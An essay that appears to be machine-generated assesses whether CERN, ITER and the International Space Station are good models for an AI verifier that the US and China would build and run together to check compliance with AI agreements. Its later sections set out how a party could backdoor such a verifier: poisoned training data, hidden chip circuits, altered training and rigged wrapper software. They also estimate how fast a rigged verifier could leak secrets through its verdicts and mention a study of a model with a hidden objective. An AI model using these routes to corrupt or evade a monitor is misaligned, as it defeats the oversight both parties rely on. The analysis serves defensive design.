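# Where CERN, ITER and the International Space Station Fail as Models for a Jointly Built AI Verifier

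## The proposed AI verifier and the three facilities

An AI verifier is an AI system that examines evidence and reports whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. The agreement might concern nuclear warheads or germ laboratories. A newer kind would have rival states limit how they train or use advanced AI systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement of this kind that would postpone the development of artificial superintelligence, potentially for decades.

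Suppose that the United States and China sign limits on AI. Each will comply only if it can tell that the other is complying, because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes, one-sided restraint could put it at a strategic disadvantage. Neither government will take the other's word or accept its inspection software, which could copy secrets or overlook violations by design. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong writes that people in Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system that relies on American companies' closed models from the interests of those companies, and that a safety pledge no outsider can check does little to reassure people in Washington.

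According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), it is extremely difficult to find or create a neutral inspector whom all the major powers would trust to examine everything and tell each side only whether the other complies. Under one proposal, states that distrust one another would instead build an AI verifier jointly, meaning that they would design, train and control it together, with none of them in sole charge.

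People who favour joint AI projects often point to three existing collaborations: the physics laboratory CERN, the fusion reactor ITER and the International Space Station (ISS). They argue that if Americans and Russians can keep a space station in orbit together, rivals should be able to build a piece of software together. Whether that follows depends on what the verifier would have to do and on what made the three facilities work.

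### What the verifier would examine and report

The inspected party is the state whose AI activity is being examined, and the inspecting party is the state that wants assurance about that activity. Technical papers call them the "prover" and the "verifier", which is confusing when the verifier is also a machine. In an agreement between two rivals, each state is both an inspected and an inspecting party.

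The least revealing evidence is about chips. Training and running advanced AI takes a great deal of computing power, which comes from specialised chips that inspectors can count. An essay in War on the Rocks sketches a scheme in which national law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that show whether anyone has altered them. The parties would jointly govern a technical secretariat, which would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request access when the evidence suggests a breach.

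Training logs reveal more. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that a developer releasing a model could attest to how much compute and data it used, how many parameters the model has, and whether particular types of data went into it. The verifier could also query a model and study its outputs. Finally, it could examine the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so every state will be reluctant to show them, but some checks may need them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers can develop many tests of a model just by querying it, but need the weights and architecture to study its internal workings.

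One reason to use an AI as the verifier is that a large training run produces more logs than a team of people could read. Secrecy is probably the better reason. A human inspector who has read a rival's training logs remembers them, but an AI can read them inside a sealed facility and report only a single sentence. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring, perhaps with AI, may allow closer inspection of large training runs without compromising secrets.

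The verifier would therefore release very little information. *International Security Applications* describes data centres with no outside connection that release only minimal, checkable statements of compliance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives an example of how narrow the question can be. Asking whether a developer trained a given model on a given dataset is verification, because the answer only confirms or refutes a claim, whereas asking what data went into the model is an assessment, which uncovers new information. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since the same paper warns that some verification methods could reveal unknown properties of a model and that a rival could gain from the discovery.

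Such a verifier can judge only the evidence it receives. If a state trains a forbidden model in a secret facility, the logs from its declared data centres will look fine, and somebody will have to find the facility by other means.

### CERN, ITER and the International Space Station

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory on the border of France and Switzerland. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, partly to rebuild European science after the Second World War. Its main work since then has been to provide accelerators that no single country could afford. Chatham House, the London policy institute, notes that over a decade, more than 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories contributed to the largest, the Large Hadron Collider. CERN now has 25 member states, which together pay more than a billion Swiss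 francs a year. They govern it through a council in which each state has two delegates and one vote. Under CERN's schedule, the collider is shut down from mid-2026 until 2030 for a major upgrade.

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor at Cadarache in southern France, intended to show that fusing hydrogen nuclei can release far more heat than it takes to keep the fuel hot. Seven members signed the founding agreement in 2006: the United States, China, Russia, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. The European Union, as host, pays a little under half of the cost, and the other six pay about 9 per cent each. They contribute mostly finished components instead of money, which is one reason why no single price exists. Estimates start at around 20 billion euros, and some are far higher. An international organisation with its own staff assembles the parts, under a council of the seven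 members. The reactor is still under construction, and in 2024 the organisation postponed the start of research operation to 2034.

The space station is a laboratory in low Earth orbit, where crews do research in weightlessness. Fifteen governments signed the agreement behind it in January 1998, the first module was launched that November, and crews have lived aboard since November 2000. Five agencies run it: NASA, Russia's Roscosmos, and the space agencies of Europe, Japan and Canada. No international organisation oversees them. Each partner supplies its own elements and keeps control of them, and NASA leads. The European Space Agency once estimated the cost of developing, assembling and running the station for at least ten years at 100 billion euros. NASA plans to bring the station down around the beginning of the 2030s, and in 2024 it hired SpaceX to build the craft that will do this.

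Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, call all three notable for cooperation among geopolitical rivals. This is truer of some than of others. For CERN, they cite scientific agreements with the Soviet Union from 1967 onwards and Russia's observer status from 1991 to 2022. Neither arrangement made Moscow a member, and CERN's council suspended the observer status within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On the space station, Americans and Russians depend on each other, but China has no part in it. Only ITER, which has yet to run an experiment, has the United States, China and Russia as full members. On membership alone, then, ITER is the closest of the three to a verifier that the United States and China would share.

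### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

The phrase "CERN for AI" covers a family of proposals with little in common except the pooling of resources. Sastry and colleagues argue that states pooled money for the three facilities because universities and even some countries could not afford the equipment, and that the compute for the most advanced AI may also become too expensive for them. A joint megaproject could provide computing resources to any large research effort, train the most advanced models itself, work on public goods such as clean energy and medicine, or study how to understand and control AI systems. Sastry and colleagues also think that rivals could build trust by raising their investments step by step, each in response to the other, and by withholding money when something worried them. They acknowledge that nobody agrees on how such an organisation would be governed, or on how it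 could satisfy everyone with a stake in it.

Ho and colleagues develop the safety version, an "AI Safety Project" based on ITER and CERN. It would recruit leading researchers and give them compute, engineers and access to advanced AI models so they can work out how to make AI reliable and harder to misuse.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes an institution to build trustworthy general-purpose AI and make Europe more competitive. It would need an estimated 30 to 35 billion euros over its first three years. Although the plan uses CERN's name, the institution would be made up of allies. Its founding members would be countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Even with this membership, the most sensitive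 programmes would run in house, with very limited outside collaboration.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, proposes a bigger merger. It would combine the efforts of many countries and companies in one civilian project, which would in time become the leading developer of AI. The project would begin with highly secure chips and data centres, then settle on a safety plan, and only then build systems well beyond human ability and spread the benefits. Brundage puts security first because thieves would probably take anything the members pooled before it was in place.

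The proposal closest to the verifier, at least in its participants, is for a single laboratory that the United States and China would own together. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that because models cost almost nothing to copy, the two countries could end their race by promising to share their best ones, but neither could believe the promise. Either state might secretly develop a better model and hand over an inferior one. The paper therefore proposes merging two of the best American and Chinese laboratories. As long as the joint laboratory stayed ahead of everyone else, both governments would know they had access to the best AI.

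Under all five proposals, members would build or study AI together. If a joint laboratory trains a good model or learns how to make models reliable, every member that paid for it benefits. A verifier differs because it produces reports, and a report of a violation is bad for one of the members that built it.

A verifier also differs from a joint laboratory in that it has to examine what members keep outside the project, while a laboratory works with what they bring to it. The laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose reassures the two governments only if it really is the best, and a government that suspects its rival of hiding a better one will want someone to inspect. Sastry and colleagues offer a partial answer. They argue that the more a state puts into a common project, the less likely it is to have a second one of similar size hidden. But this is an inference from budgets, and it gets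 weaker as training gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues cited estimates in 2023 that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years.

Several of these writers separate the two tasks. Ho and colleagues leave compliance monitoring out of their safety project and give it to another body, which most resembles regulators and the nuclear inspectorate. Brundage mentions that sceptical third parties need a way to verify the safety of AI systems without weakening their security, but treats this as an issue related to a CERN for AI, not as the project's purpose. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) separates the tasks in a purely American setting, where one project builds the AI and a designated project at a national laboratory develops ways to verify treaties. So most people who invoke CERN do not propose it as a model for verification,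 and anyone who does goes further than they did.

### What governments have proposed so far

One head of government has already called for an AI verifier, though for a treaty on another subject. On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) describes the announcement as a surprise. The convention has no verification system, and the United States had refused to support one in 2001 after years of negotiation. Russia called the idea "brilliant". But Trump gave the topic less than two minutes, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), and by early December 2025 Fluegel could find no further action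 from the administration.

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* gives some details the speech left out. The system would read member states' annual reports, along with scientific papers, patents, budgets and procurement notices, and flag unusual changes, such as a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing. It would produce leads for human analysts rather than verdicts, and the state in question would get a chance to reply.

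Even this modest design has a data problem. Of the 113 states that submitted reports for 2025, 74 restricted access to them, so a system that learned only from public data would miss most of the relevant information and focus on the most open states. The choice of operator is also a problem. Trump spoke of American leadership and of a system that everyone can trust, but some governments will resist a system that one country or one company controls. Building it jointly is a natural response to that objection.

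No jointly built verifier for AI agreements appears to exist as of December 2026, and there is not yet a binding US–China agreement for one to check. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably out of reach for now, according to a July commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which recommended that each country reduce the risks on its own.

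The technology is promising on paper but mostly unbuilt. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is fairly hopeful that, with a serious effort, states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years. One scheme would require special verification hardware inside the data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, that could run computations without exposing the secrets in them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* summarises the sceptics' case that countries would refuse any monitoring that might leak secrets, and that the methods for preventing leaks are not yet robust. Demand for verification tools is growing. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing the frontier of automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI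 Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Working prototypes of AI inspectors exist in other fields. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) describes a Chinese system for telling nuclear warheads from decoys, but scientists at a single country's institute developed it.

### When a difference defeats a precedent

People who appeal to CERN, ITER and the space station seldom set the argument out in full. Applied to a verifier, it would run roughly as follows:

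1. Rival states have built and run CERN, ITER and the space station together.
2. A jointly built AI verifier resembles these projects in everything that their success depended on.
3. Therefore rival states can build and run an AI verifier together.

The first premise holds for the space station and the construction of ITER, but for CERN only if guests count. The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Any two projects differ in countless ways, so a difference alone, such as that CERN collides protons while a verifier reads logs, does not refute it.

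A difference between the verifier and one of the facilities defeats the precedent only if the facility's success depended on the feature that differs and nothing in the verifier's case would serve the same purpose. Even then, a verifier may still be possible, but its supporters need evidence from somewhere else.

A verifier would differ from the three facilities in cost, but that difference does not make them poor models. States pooled their money for the facilities because of the expense, which still gives them a reason to stay. A verifier would probably cost much less than a fusion reactor, and either the United States or China could pay for one alone. But neither would let a verifier built solely by the other into its data centres, so each needs the other's acceptance, as CERN's members needed one another's money.

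The partners in all three facilities want a working machine and a true result. ITER can install a magnet from Russia because a member that deliberately shipped a faulty one would spoil an experiment it had helped pay for. A state that breaks an agreement on AI, however, wants the verifier to report that it has complied.

Every state is also an inspecting party, but this gives it a reason to want the verifier to be accurate about its rival, not about itself. A backdoor is a hidden feature of a chip, program or model that makes it serve whoever planted it when a secret condition is met. A state that managed to plant one could have a verifier that works when inspecting its rival but fails when inspecting the state itself. Mutual inspection therefore does not replace the common interest that keeps ITER's suppliers honest, and neither does anything else about building the verifier jointly, so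 this difference passes the test.

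## Open publication and the secrets a verifier must protect

Partners who all want a true result have little reason to hide it from one another. CERN, ITER and the space station all require their members to share information, but they also allow exceptions, and the designers of a verifier can learn more from those exceptions than from the general rule.

### What the facilities share and what they withhold

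CERN is the most open of the three. Article II of its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires it to publish the results of its experimental and theoretical work or otherwise make them generally available. The same sentence forbids it any concern with "work for military requirements". This ban makes the duty to publish easier to accept, because a laboratory that does no military work produces little that a government would want to classify. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) notes that the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, Russia, has a comparable rule that its results may serve only peaceful purposes.

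CERN's members can still keep secrets. Article III asks them to help share scientific and technical information, but each may decide for itself to withhold anything whose release it considers contrary to its security. This exemption has probably done CERN little harm, because colliding protons doesn't require government secrets.

ITER's members include commercial and military rivals, and their rules are more restrictive. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) also requires ITER to publish its scientific results, but only after a reasonable period in which inventors can protect their rights. A member owns what it invents during the project but must license it free of charge to every other member for publicly funded fusion research. Even a member with a small share of the cost can therefore use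 all of the project's inventions in such research.

Trade secrets that a supplier already had get more protection. The supplier's government must ensure that the ITER Organization can use them to build, run and repair the reactor, but only under a confidentiality arrangement. The organisation pays damages if it misuses them. The other members have no right to them free of charge, and the agreement does not oblige any member to transfer technology against its own export-control laws.

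The space station's partners share less than those of CERN or ITER. *Article 19 Exchange of Data and Goods*, the Japanese space agency JAXA's copy of the relevant part of the station agreement, commits each partner to provide the technical data and goods that the others need for their share of the work. Partners normally share data about interfaces, integration and safety without restriction, so that their modules fit together and do not endanger the crew. A partner may attach a notice to detailed design and manufacturing data, and to related software, limiting who can use them and for what. Partners transfer classified data only if both sides agree.

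Members of the US Congress worried about how well NASA guarded the technology it sent abroad, according to *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. NASA was then planning to export encryption technology that the International Space Station needed for secure commands. The Bureau of Industry and Security grants a licence exception for American exports to the station in *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, which also covers exports for nuclear safeguards and chemical weapons inspections. American export law therefore already makes some room for verification, though a jointly built AI verifier would probably need its own provision.

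All three facilities are open mainly about what their members produce together, and let members protect what they bring. This division suits a verifier much less well. Its joint product is a short statement about compliance, which the parties could publish if they wished, but nearly everything sensitive is in what the members bring, and the verifier has to read it.

### What openness does for a joint project

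Open publication has three practical benefits at these facilities. Governments have no reason to spy on CERN for results it will publish anyway. Physicists with no stake in an experiment can check the analysis and find mistakes, without anyone having to hire them. Publication also gives members their return, because a country that pays for a fifth of an accelerator gets all of the results for its scientists to use.

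A verifier's members could do without gaining knowledge from it, because they would join for assurance about their rivals and would get it. Secrecy would cause two more serious problems. A facility full of a rival's unpublished methods is an obvious target for espionage, and errors in a verifier may go unnoticed if outsiders cannot study it. Under the test for relevant differences, CERN's openness is therefore a poor guide unless something else can discourage spying and expose mistakes. Whether something else can do so depends on which secrets are at stake, because the parties would need to hide different things from different people.

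### Three kinds of secret

The most obvious secrets a verifier must protect are the inspected party's weights, training methods and customer data. Publishing the weights would give the model to everyone, including people who would remove its safeguards. Publishing a training method would let rivals catch up without repeating the research. Customer data belong to people and firms that never signed the agreement, and nobody can make the data private again after a leak.

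A data centre may also hold state secrets. Daley points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor checking only whether a training run stayed below a threshold could also learn how fast the state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

A dispute in September 2026 showed how sensitive even ordinary access to a model has become. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and three other Chinese companies of distilling American models, that is, training their own models on the American models' outputs, on an "industrial scale". By the agencies' account, the companies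 sent questions through standard interfaces, cloud providers, resellers and shared subscriptions rather than stealing weights, and since late 2024 had collected billions of tokens (words or parts of words) in millions of exchanges. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to its use on this scale to extract restricted capabilities, in breach of the American companies' terms.

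China's commerce ministry called the US accusations against Chinese AI firms groundless and said distillation is a common, neutral practice that American companies also use, according to *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (Xinhua, 2026). The foreign ministry urged Washington to refrain from smears, the Associated Press reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026).

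A verifier faces much the same problem whoever is right. If a government treats answers that any paying customer can buy as a strategic loss, it will not let a rival's software ask an unreleased model unlimited questions and send the answers back to the rival. The agencies also advise American companies that suspect distillation to subtly alter their models' responses. A company that did this to a verifier would corrupt the inspection, and could then claim that it had mistaken the verifier's questions for distillation.

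The inspecting party must also keep secret which inconsistencies its tests look for, how large a discrepancy they tolerate, and what its intelligence services have already found out. If it published all this, a party that wanted to cheat would know how much it could falsify and where. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes a related "disclosure dilemma", in which a state that reveals its evidence of a rival's cheating may weaken its own ability to detect cheating later. CERN does not face this problem, because publishing a detector's design does not change how the particles it measures behave.

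Joint construction makes these methods harder to hide, because a state that helps design the tests knows what they are. The parties can partly make up for this loss of secrecy by having the verifier select training records at random, so that both know exactly how it checks a record but neither can predict which records it will check. This works much better against large violations than small ones. If a state has falsified 5 per cent of its records, a random sample of 100 will include at least one falsified record more than 99 per cent of the time. If it has falsified only one record in a thousand, the same sample will include one less than 10 per cent of the time.

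The verifier's weights are a different sort of secret, because the inspected party is the one that would misuse them. A state with its own copy could test falsified logs in private until one passed, then submit it. Keeping the weights from outsiders would not prevent this, since the states that might cheat are the ones that trained the verifier. But if nobody may see the weights, neither government can examine what it is relying on. The parties would have to let each other audit the weights without taking a copy away, for instance by confining the weights to a sealed room.

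If the builders kept training the verifier on the logs it inspects, its weights would also contain traces of both states' secrets, and anyone who obtained the weights might be able to extract some of them. The builders can avoid this by never training the verifier on inspection data, but then it will not learn from the cases it inspects.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms control has long faced the same difficulty. Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely agree to limit their arms, even when an agreement would save both sides money. They find the usual answer, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side in. But inspectors who can see whether a base holds forbidden weapons can also see how to attack it.

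Coe and Vaynman model one state that is tempted to arm in secret and a rival that watches it. In each period the tempted state can pay a cost, k, to try to arm, and it succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the rival still notices it with probability τ. The rival can offer better terms as a reward for compliance, up to S, the value that the deal creates compared with its collapse. A deal without inspectors is possible only if

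δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here G is what the tempted state would gain by arming successfully, compared with its position after the deal collapses, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheating state could lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost.

Suppose, for illustration, that δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, S = 1, G = 5 and k = 0.09. The deal then holds only if τ is at least one third. If satellites and spies detect only one failed attempt in five, the two states need inspectors to raise τ. But inspectors also learn things that would help their own side in a conflict, and if they learn enough, their government does better by breaking the deal and using what they learned. If no level of access both deters cheating and keeps the inspected state safe, no deal is possible.

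Coe and Vaynman find the pattern in three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War, although it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which spies could count without permission. Despite this trade-off, Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that states which expect deception sometimes take a calculated risk on intensive verification when domestic politics are in flux.

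In the model's terms, an AI verifier is attractive because it could raise τ without teaching the rival anything else. Daley doubts that raising τ can be separated so neatly from revealing other information. The analysis that detects a forbidden training run can also uncover other facts in data that looked harmless when the parties agreed to share it. A series of compliance statements may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of when chips are available or out of service may reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. Even a very narrow report, combined with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring, can help a rival estimate when the next model will appear. The inspected state also has to worry about what a rival's future systems will infer from data the rival stores today.

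According to Daley, these fears reinforce themselves, so a better monitor can make an agreement harder to reach. A state that fears unintended disclosure restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more intrusive monitoring, which revives the original fear.

This is a serious objection to monitoring that sends records abroad, where the other side can keep them and study them again. It has less force against a verifier that reads the records in a sealed facility and then deletes them, since a future system cannot reanalyse deleted data. Even then, the reports leave the facility, and their timing is visible. Daley does not estimate how much a rival could learn from them, which would depend on the number of reports and how much each one contains.

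### Public designs and restricted access

Cryptographers have long designed ciphers to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key, so they can publish a design and let strangers look for flaws. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* contains the most developed plan for applying this idea to AI chips, through devices called flexHEGs. They are meant to do the job of a neutral inspector, since the major powers cannot find one.

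Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor, that has access to all the data and instructions going in and out of the AI chip. The processor would check a claim about the AI chip's work and sign the result with a private key. It could combine signed claims from many chips into a more general one, such as that a developer trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism would wipe the keys and all other secrets inside it. The design would be fully open source, so engineers in any country could examine it, while the key and the data stayed hidden.

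For the hardware and its software, this could replace much of the error-checking that CERN gets from publication. It would do less for an AI verifier running on them, because nobody can yet reliably work out what a large model will do by reading its weights, as an engineer can by reading a program. The parties could publish the verifier's architecture, its training procedure and the questions it is allowed to answer. They would still have to test whether the trained system judges correctly, and the full results would be useful to a cheat.

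Daley proposes giving different people different levels of access. Some tests of a monitoring system could be public, with threat models agreed in advance, disclosed funding and independent replication. More sensitive tests would go to a panel whose members hold security clearances or have the trust of both sides. The panel would publish its conclusions and margins of uncertainty but not its methods. The space station partners do something similar when they exchange interface data freely but attach notices to design data. A notice, however, only restricts how the recipient may use information it already holds. That may be enough protection for the drawings of a valve, whose owner can complain about misuse later, but a complaint can't undo the copying of a model's weights. The panel has a similar weakness, since its members will remember what they read, and it helps only if both governments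 trust its judgement.

### How much a yes-or-no answer can leak

Restricting what leaves the facility protects secrets better than restricting what people do with it afterwards. If a verifier gives 10,000 yes-or-no verdicts a day, each verdict carries at most one bit of information, so together they carry at most 10,000 bits a day, whatever the verifier has read.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits. If someone rigged the verifier so that every verdict leaked one bit of the weights, copying them at 10,000 verdicts a day would take 1.6 billion days, or over four million years. Distillation needs less information, but leaking a billion tokens of the model's answers, at about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,000, would still take more than 4,600 years.

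Training methods are much more exposed. Some of a laboratory's most valuable ideas may well fit in a five-kilobyte description, about two pages of text. That is 40,000 bits, which could leak in four days.

The four-day figure is a worst case. To send a full bit with every verdict, a rigged verifier would have to report violations about half the time, and somebody would notice. If it could report a violation only once in a thousand verdicts without being noticed, each verdict would carry about 0.011 bits on average, and leaking the same two pages would take almost a year. The parties can also slow the leak by asking fewer questions. At ten verdicts a day, even a verifier that sent a full bit every time would need about eleven years.

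These sums count only the verdicts, but an observer can also learn something from a late answer or a refusal to answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) finds a similar problem in debate, a way of overseeing AI systems through argument and cross-examination. Even accurate transcripts can gradually disclose a great deal, and the paper recommends counting what an aborted exchange reveals. It suggests limiting who can read the transcripts, how long exchanges last and how precise the reports are, but warns that each limit may affect whether the overseer reaches the right answer. For a verifier, the parties could release verdicts in batches at fixed times and treat every refusal as one of the permitted answers.

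Some bits of information are worth more than others. Whether a rival has begun its largest training run is a single bit, but a government might value it more than several pages of technical detail. So a limit on how much information is revealed has to be combined with an agreed list of questions.

### What nobody has built yet

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, gives the fullest account of how to check AI work confidentially. It covers AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. The inspected party first declares what its chips did, preferably through technology that hides the details. The inspecting party must then confirm that the declared work happened as described and obeyed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no hidden ones exist. The paper proposes six largely independent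 layers of evidence, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

| Layer | What it would do | Main gap or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Record what each chip ran, for confidential analysis | Nobody can yet verify the work reliably if its owner disguises the code, or easily confirm that a finished chip matches its design |
| Network taps | Copy the data passing between chips and compare them with the declaration | Engineers still need suitable taps, and a way to show that a cluster ran only the declared work |
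| Analogue sensors | Measure power use and similar signals to see whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Tests must catch code and data that someone has designed to fool a partial re-run |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations privately | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
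| National intelligence | Collect evidence without the other side's help | Third parties find it hard to check |

Some chips already have basic versions of the security features, but according to the paper, states could probably get round the chip, tap and sensor layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start soonest, but their information passes through human memory, which is the leak an AI verifier is supposed to prevent. A state might also hide small violations within the sensors' margin of error.

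The flexHEG proposal is at a similar stage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expresses confidence that some version is feasible, but predicts that early versions will compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules they can check. Counting computation is among the simpler tasks, while testing what a model can do is much harder because a developer can train it to do badly on the test. The inspecting party would therefore want to check for such training, which the proposal describes as very difficult to do without exposing the rest of the training history.

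## Building in parts when no party trusts the others' parts

States that build a verifier jointly must protect their secrets from it and also rely on parts made by a rival. ITER and the International Space Station have relied on such parts for decades, so they look like strong precedents on this point.

### How ITER and the space station divide the work

ITER's members make most of their contributions in kind, as finished components. Europe supplies five of the nine sectors of the steel vessel that will hold the fuel, and South Korea supplies the other four. Europe and Japan made the large magnets that surround the vessel. The United States is responsible for the central magnet, whose superconducting cable came from Japan. ITER's international staff set the specification for each component, and a member's own agency hires manufacturers to meet it. The member then receives a fixed credit towards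 its contribution, whatever the component cost to make. A single manufacturer could probably have made all nine sectors more cheaply, but the members wanted their own industries to learn how to build a reactor.

Nobody at ITER has to take a supplier's word for the quality of a component. Engineers tested samples of the magnet cable in Switzerland under conditions like those in the reactor. Early samples for the central magnet lost performance under repeated loading, so the designers changed the twist of the strands. Engineers found other faults only after delivery. A leak test revealed cracks in the cooling pipes of a heat shield, and measurements showed that the edges of some vessel sectors were the wrong shape. Workers had to lift out a sector they had already installed. The repairs were slow and costly, but engineers found the faults with ordinary instruments, and every member wanted them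 found.

The space station's partners keep their work further apart. Russia built the first module, Zarya, with American money, and the United States built the second, Unity. In December 1998 a shuttle crew joined the two through an adapter with an American fitting at one end and a Russian-designed one at the other. The partners agree on specifications for such an interface, such as dimensions, loads, power and data, and otherwise design their modules in their own way. The Russian and American segments run on different voltages, with converters between them. Yet the segments depend on each other, because the station has relied heavily on Russian engines to stay in orbit and American solar panels supply power to both.

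Partners in the International Space Station agree on the interfaces between their modules, and each can keep most of its own module private. This is safe enough because a serious fault soon affects everyone aboard. In August 2018 the station's air pressure fell slightly, and the crew traced the leak to a two-millimetre hole in a docked Russian spacecraft. Someone appeared to have drilled it, which led to talk of sabotage, but the crew could patch the hole without establishing who had made it.

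Shared construction works at both facilities because engineers can test a part against a specification, faults that the tests miss show up in use, and no member gains from a part that fails. A backdoored part of a verifier, by contrast, would pass its tests and work normally for years, and when it failed, the state that supplied it would benefit.

### Where a backdoor could enter an AI verifier

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* calls this a "verification backdoor", which would let a state feign compliance. The paper compares four possible areas of cooperation between rivals: verification, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. It assesses each for the risk that cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a partner an opening to do harm. According to the paper, cooperation is easier on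 verification and protocols than on the other two. That is encouraging for joint research into verification methods, but a jointly trained verifier would also be shared infrastructure, which the paper describes as vulnerable to tampering by a collaborator.

The first opening for tampering is in the chips that train and run the verifier. Current inspection techniques cannot rule out undeclared circuits among the millions of transistors in a modern chip, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026). An acceptance test, which checks a chip's answers to sample calculations, would miss a hidden circuit that stayed inactive during the test.

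The training data would be hard to check. A verifier would learn to recognise violations from examples, and many of these would have to come from the parties, since few others have records of large training runs. A state could include examples that teach the verifier to overlook a certain kind of record. Each might look harmless to a reader, and the full set would be far too large to read. A large volume of untampered data does not offer much protection either. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes, although the largest was trained on over twenty times as much data as the smallest.

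Whoever runs the computers could depart from the agreed data or settings during training, or train the model further afterwards. The resulting model might score just as well on the agreed tests. Training logs could expose the change, unless the same people had falsified them too.

Someone could swap the file of finished weights between approval and installation, but this is the easiest substitution to catch. The parties can compute a hash of the approved file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the installed file. A match proves that the installed file is the one they approved, but not that the approved file was free of tampering.

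Finally, ordinary software has to feed records to the model and turn its output into a verdict. A backdoor in this software could drop a record or change an answer without altering the model. Engineers can prove mathematically that a small program does what its specification requires. *In Which Areas* notes that most such methods struggle with large software systems and are inadequate for language models. The builders therefore have good reason to keep this software very small.

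Acceptance tests at every stage sample only the conditions the testers thought of. If a backdoor's trigger has a one-in-a-billion chance of arising in any one test, a million tests would miss it 99.9 per cent of the time. Engineers can test a magnet at the heaviest load it will ever carry and be fairly sure that lighter loads are safe. A model has no equivalent test, because its behaviour on one input doesn't limit its behaviour on another.

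### What researchers can find in a finished model

Auditors do better when they can examine more of a system. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data as well as query it, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and failed. A government that can only query a jointly built verifier has the same limited access as the fourth team.

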